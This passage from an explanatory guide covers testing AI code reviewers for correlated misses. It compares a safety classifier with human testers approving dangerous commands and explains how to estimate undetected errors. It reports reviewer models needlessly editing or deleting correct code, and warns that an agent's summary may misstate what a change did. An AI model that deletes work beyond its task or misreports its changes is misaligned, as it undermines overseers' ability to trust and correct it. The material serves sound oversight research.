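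Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Like the agents in Kraishan's experiment, participants noticed faulty work much more readily when something visibly failed. A visible failure also made them more careful afterwards, but perhaps only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

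The result is less discouraging for refunds than it sounds. Participants did best on a billing task that involved refunds and cancelled charges, resolving 75% of the defects. The experiment also tested mainly attention and programming skill. Participants could find every defect from the task description and the code, so the experiment couldn't measure the value of knowing a business.

A human reviewer can still share the author's sources. Someone who first reads "converts dollars to cents, all tests pass" may then look for confirmation on the page on units, just as an AI reviewer would. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human approval is not a meaningful control if the person gets the wrong evidence or reviews the change after it has taken effect.

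The shop can make better use of a person's time by showing them the result of the change, for example "paid $49.99, refund $4,999.00". They can see in seconds that this is wrong, without knowing the code. A script should produce the line from the bank record and the outgoing request, because an agent's summary might repeat the intended amount instead of the one in the request.

People can also contribute before there is anything to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers already do some oversight in advance, by setting limits for an agent and planning the work with it. The refunds that the finance staff work out by hand are most useful if they are ready at this stage, because every later check can use them.

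### What each check shares, catches and costs

For the refund change, the reconciliation is probably the best check to add first, because the records already exist and it catches both the wrong unit and the refunded shipping. A change to a help page leaves no comparable record, but a quick look by a person may be enough.

| Check | What it can share with the author | What it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
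| Running the code | The choice of inputs and the idea of a correct result | Crashes and results that are plainly wrong | Usually little computing time, plus a safe place to run it |
| Tests written before the change | The request or document behind the expected values | Departures from those values, including damage to existing functions | Time to write the tests and keep them current |
| Self-checks in the program | The author's assumptions, if the author writes them | Impossible values during a run, even when the final result looks normal | Skilled work and false alarms |
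| Comparison with outside records | Old mistakes in the records, or a matching script the author can edit | Wrong facts about the world, such as the unit | Access to the records and time to investigate mismatches |
| Machine-checked proof | The statement, its definitions and the model of the environment | Every violation of the statement within its stated limits | A great deal of model work, and careful reading of the statement |
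| Human review | The author's summary and the same documents | Conflicts with knowledge that no file contains, and results that make no sense | Minutes of skilled attention per change, which people can't sustain for every change |

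## Measuring whether the reviewer misses the author's errors

The shop can't look up its reviewer's conditional miss rate, because the rate depends on the author model, the repository and the files both models read. Public records of AI reviewing AI don't contain it either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that these records rarely reveal which model is behind a product, and that nobody has established which changes were really wrong. A team therefore has to run its own test, with errors it already knows about:

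1. Collect errors the author model really made.
2. Plant more errors, some only in the finished work and some in a document the author reads before it starts.
3. Pair each wrong change with a correct one that differs as little as possible.
4. Review all of them in copies of the workspace, varying the reviewer's model, conversation and files separately.
5. Record who caught each error.
6. Calculate the conditional miss rate, the number of joint misses compared with what chance would produce, and φ.

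### Finding errors the author really made

Testing on real errors matters because fixed examples can make a reviewer look better than it is, as Khullar and colleagues found when models judged their own fresh work. The shop's bug reports and the reviewer's past comments both give a distorted sample of those errors. The reviewer's miss rate is 100% on bugs that reached customers, because it approved them all, and zero on errors it commented on, because it caught them all.

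A fairer sample of errors doesn't depend on what the reviewer did at the time. The shop can pick changes at random and have a person check them against bank records. It can also have the author repeat old tasks with known results and keep the attempts that go wrong. The second method is faster, but if the author errs in 10% of its changes, collecting 100 errors still requires about 1,000 attempts. The shop should save each error with the workspace exactly as the author saw it.

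Famous public projects are a less suitable source, because a reviewer may remember how their bugs were fixed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 changes that various coding agents had written for Django, a popular web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Given only the bug reports, Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its review seemed to draw on memory of the fixes, and 46% otherwise. Harder bugs might explain that difference, but using private code largely avoids the question of how memory affects the review.

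### Planting an error in the work or in a document

Real errors are slow to collect, but a team can plant as many errors as it needs. A long-standing objection is that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites this as a reason early attempts to estimate reliability by planting errors were inaccurate. Copying the AI author's past mistakes into new places should work better than inventing mistakes.

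The shop plants an error in a document by putting the wrong unit on the page in a copy of the repository. It then gives the author the refund task and keeps the change if the author multiplies by 100. Old versions of a team's files are a good source of realistic errors. For example, Xu and Wu found that for 24 days an AGENTS.md file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex CLI contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

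The shop then has the same wrong change reviewed twice, once with the wrong page and once with the corrected one. The code is identical, so any consistent difference comes from the page. Arslan's audit likewise removed one field and left the rest of the reports alone. Correct changes also need to be reviewed with both versions of the page, because a reviewer told that the shop stores amounts in dollars may reject code that rightly leaves the amount alone.

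| | Page correct (cents) | Page wrong (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, which multiplies by 100 | Errors the reviewer misses without a misleading page | Errors it misses when the page supports them |
| Correct code | Ordinary false alarms | Good code it rejects because of the page |

Without the bottom row, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows that models can object even to correct code. Three models got five correct pull requests to review and fix, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When an outside rule checker first reported that nothing needed fixing, the models left the code alone every time.

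Telling a reviewer to fix things encourages it to make edits, so a reviewer that only gives a verdict may do better. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at its default effort rejected only two of 35 correct changes, but it accepted 26 of the 55 wrong ones. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as in their Django data, a reviewer with these error rates raises the share of correct changes from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted.

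### Changing one thing at a time

A sensible starting point is the author's model in a new session with the full repository. The shop can then try three variations, each of which changes one thing:

- another model, with the same files and prompt
- the author's own conversation, with the same model and files
- the finance staff's worked examples as an extra file, with the same model and a new session

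If a reviewer gets both a new model and the worked examples and then catches more errors, nobody can tell which one helped. The variation that includes the author's conversation needs errors the author has just made in that conversation, because pasting in an old change would make it a fixed example again.

The reviewer also shouldn't be able to look up the answer. Shen and colleagues ran each review in a sealed copy of the project with no internet access except to the model, and left out the official fix and the tests that decided the labels. In the shop's copy, someone has to remove later versions of the repository, which may contain the correction.

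The test uses 100 wrong and 100 correct changes, two versions of the page and four settings, so it takes 1,600 reviews. Shen and colleagues paid about $0.09 per review for Opus 5.5 at medium effort. At that price, the reviews would cost about $150 in total. Reviews in a larger repository may cost more, and preparing the cases will probably cost much more than running them.

### Working through a real table

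A test Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how to read the results. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

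The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 937. Both caught the same 137 commands, the classifier alone caught another 800, and the testers alone caught six.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses had been unrelated, the number missed by both would have been about:

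910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100

The actual number was 110. From the four inner cells of the table, φ is:

φ = (137 × 110 − 800 × 6) / √(143 × 910 × 937 × 116) = 0.09

Although this looks like near independence, adding a tester to the classifier would catch only six more commands, lowering the share that gets through from 11.0% to 10.4%. That is mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind. At their overall rate of 14%, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught six, or 5%, so their conditional miss rate was 95%.

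The φ of 0.09 also makes the link look weaker than it was. With miss rates as unequal as 86% and 11%, φ can't go above 0.14, and it would reach that only if the testers caught none of the classifier's misses. A formula that Nogueira and colleagues use for pairs of programs shows whether the excess could be chance:

Z = (joint misses − expected) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of errors that each check missed, and T is the total number of errors. Here Z is 2.8, which means the excess is 2.8 times its usual random variation and would seldom occur by chance.

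Fatigue also affected the result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline alone wouldn't link their misses to the classifier's, because the classifier's performance stayed flat. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. The test used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure either check's false-alarm rate.

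A team shouldn't expect a φ of 0.09 from two models that read the same files. The testers were people glancing at a prompt, and the classifier was a model comparing an action with the user's request. They shared no document that described the dangerous command as safe.

### Two reviewers and a wrong page

Suppose the shop tests two reviewers on 200 wrong changes. Reviewer A is the author's model in a new session, and reviewer B comes from another developer. Each reviews every change twice, once with the relevant page correct and once with it wrong. These numbers are invented:

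| | Page correct | Page wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by A | 40 | 120 |
| Missed by B | 50 | 125 |
| Missed by both | 16 | 108 |
| Expected if misses were unrelated | 10 | 75 |
| φ | 0.17 | 0.70 |

In this example, the wrong page misleads both reviewers about 100 of the changes. On the other 100, they miss errors at the same rates as before.

With correct pages, reviewer B reduces the errors that get through from 40 to 16. With wrong pages, it reduces them only from 120 to 108, so a team that tested only with correct pages would overestimate how well it works. The workspace raises joint misses from 8% to 54%, although the code is the same.

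φ rises too in this example, but it doesn't have to. If the pages misled almost everyone, each reviewer might miss 198 of the 200 errors, with 196 in common. φ would then be about −0.01, because the two checks hardly vary and there is nothing left to correlate. The shop should therefore compare the joint misses with and without the wrong page before it looks at φ.

The overall miss rate depends on how often the author's real errors come from wrong documents, which the shop can learn from the errors it collected first. If 10% of them do, the two reviewers together miss 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 54%, or about 13%, of the errors.

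### Separating easy errors from hard ones

Some errors are hard for any reviewer, and in the difficulty model from N-version programming, this alone makes reviewers' misses correlate. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 easy errors and 60 of 100 hard ones, and their misses are unrelated within each group. They will both miss one easy error and 36 hard ones, for a total of 37 joint misses. In the combined table, each reviewer misses 70 of 200 errors, so the expected number of joint misses under independence is 24.5. As a result, φ is 0.27 for the combined table, even though it is zero within each group.

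The team should sort the errors by difficulty before it sees the results, for example by how many files a reviewer has to open to find each one. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases to account for difficulty. The average Z was 2.0 for ordinary tests and 3.4 for edge cases, so the correlation remained after the split, though difficulty could still vary within each group.

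They also left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences between programs. A team measuring misses has to keep the errors that every reviewer misses, because those errors ship. Shen and colleagues lost three such cases by accident when a faulty script failed to recognise certain test failures and replaced the changes. They later gave the three changes to all three of their models at every effort setting, and all 27 reviews accepted them, although two of the changes were wrong.

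### Deciding what counts as a catch

Scoring a reviewer requires deciding whether its comment describes the known error. A program can do this quickly but unreliably. Song's scoring gave credit to any comment that pointed to the right line. If the shop used that rule, a reviewer that only suggested a better variable name on the line with the multiplication would get credit for catching the unit error.

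A program can also overlook real catches. If it overlooks both reviewers' catches of the same badly described errors, it records false joint misses and raises φ. A person should read a sample of both the matches and the failed matches without knowing which reviewer wrote what.

The list of errors can be wrong too. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, which had come from automated tests, and corrected 11. They relabeled eight changes from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Rechecking only the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the label would have been quicker, but every correction would then have favored the reviewer.

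Even after the correction, an AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked something the bug report didn't require. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. The shop can reduce this problem by having the finance staff settle what each refund should have been before the reviews start.

### How much a small test can tell

If a reviewer catches all 100 errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. When there are no misses, this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of errors. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs a test in which the reviewer catches all of about 300 errors. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and got the same verdict every time, but by a similar calculation, up to about 16% of verdicts could still change on a second try.

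The range of plausible miss rates is wider when the reviewer misses some errors. Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of 55 wrong changes (47%), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Estimating φ takes even more data, because two unrelated checks can easily give a φ anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 on 100 errors.

These figures assume that each error is separate evidence. If five errors are in one file and the reviewer doesn't open it, it misses all five for one reason. A common correction, for groups of m errors whose results have a correlation of r, is:

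effective number of errors = number of errors / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five errors per file and a correlation of 0.25, 200 errors provide only as much information as 100 independent errors. Correcting for this clustering can eliminate a finding, as it did for a result about planted defects in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review. The shop would have the same problem if all 200 of its wrong changes came from the page on units. It would need wrong changes from many different pages to learn about wrong pages in general.

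### Estimating the errors nobody found

On ordinary pull requests, a team doesn't know how many errors there are. It can make a rough estimate from the overlap between the errors two reviewers find, using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. If most do, the population is probably not much larger than the first catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections to 1992.

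El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the formula for two reviewers:

errors found by neither ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 28, with 20 in common. The second found two thirds of the errors the first had found. If it also found two thirds of all the errors, there are 42 in total. The two reviewers found 38 different errors between them, so both missed four. The formula gives the same answer, 10 × 8 / 20 = 4.

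Estimating missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings works only if one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the odds that the other finds it. When both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their findings overlap a lot and they appear to have found nearly everything. A wrong page in the shared workspace makes this worse, because the errors it hides from both reviewers don't affect the overlap.

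Song's planted errors show how far off the estimate can be. For the reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4, the formula gives 21 × 29 / 35, or about 17 remaining errors, but the actual number was 65.

The method has a similar record with human inspectors. Briand and colleagues tried several versions on requirements documents that NASA's software professionals had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two years later, El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive. In their simulations, a version that corrects for small samples led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Both findings can be right, because estimates that are too low can still pick out the worst documents. But the simulations varied the difficulty of the defects and the ability of the inspectors,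 which is different from having one page mislead every inspector.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use overlapping records to estimate how many people have a disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the doctors who enter a diagnosis in the hospital database often also report the case elsewhere, so the two sources are not independent and the estimate is probably too low. It recommends using at least three sources. For the shop, the comparison with bank records could be the third.

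A range is more honest than a single number. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes how to calculate one from assumed limits on how strongly the sources are linked. With two reviewers, a simple version multiplies the estimate by the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by the first × found only by the second)

The ratio is 1 when the reviewers miss errors independently, and in Song's data it was about 3.7. The shop can calculate its own ratio by planting errors and counting how many both reviewers miss. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the estimate of four remaining errors becomes a range of 4 to 16. The planted errors must include some that come from wrong documents, or the upper limit will be too low as well.

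### When to measure again

A result applies only to the setup that produced it, and small differences can matter. When Shen and colleagues lowered Opus 5.5's effort setting from medium to low and kept the same prompt, the share of wrong changes it accepted rose from 47% to 67%. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its August comparison with Codex, because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

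The shop should record the model, effort setting, prompt and instruction file version with every result. It should repeat at least some of the reviews when any of these changes, even if the only change is an edit to AGENTS.md.

The team should hold some cases back when it adjusts the reviewer's prompt. If it keeps adjusting the prompt until the reviewer catches every known error, catching those errors is no longer strong evidence that the reviewer will catch new ones. The team also needs to collect fresh errors whenever it changes the author model, since the new model may no longer confuse cents with dollars but could make mistakes the old one never did.
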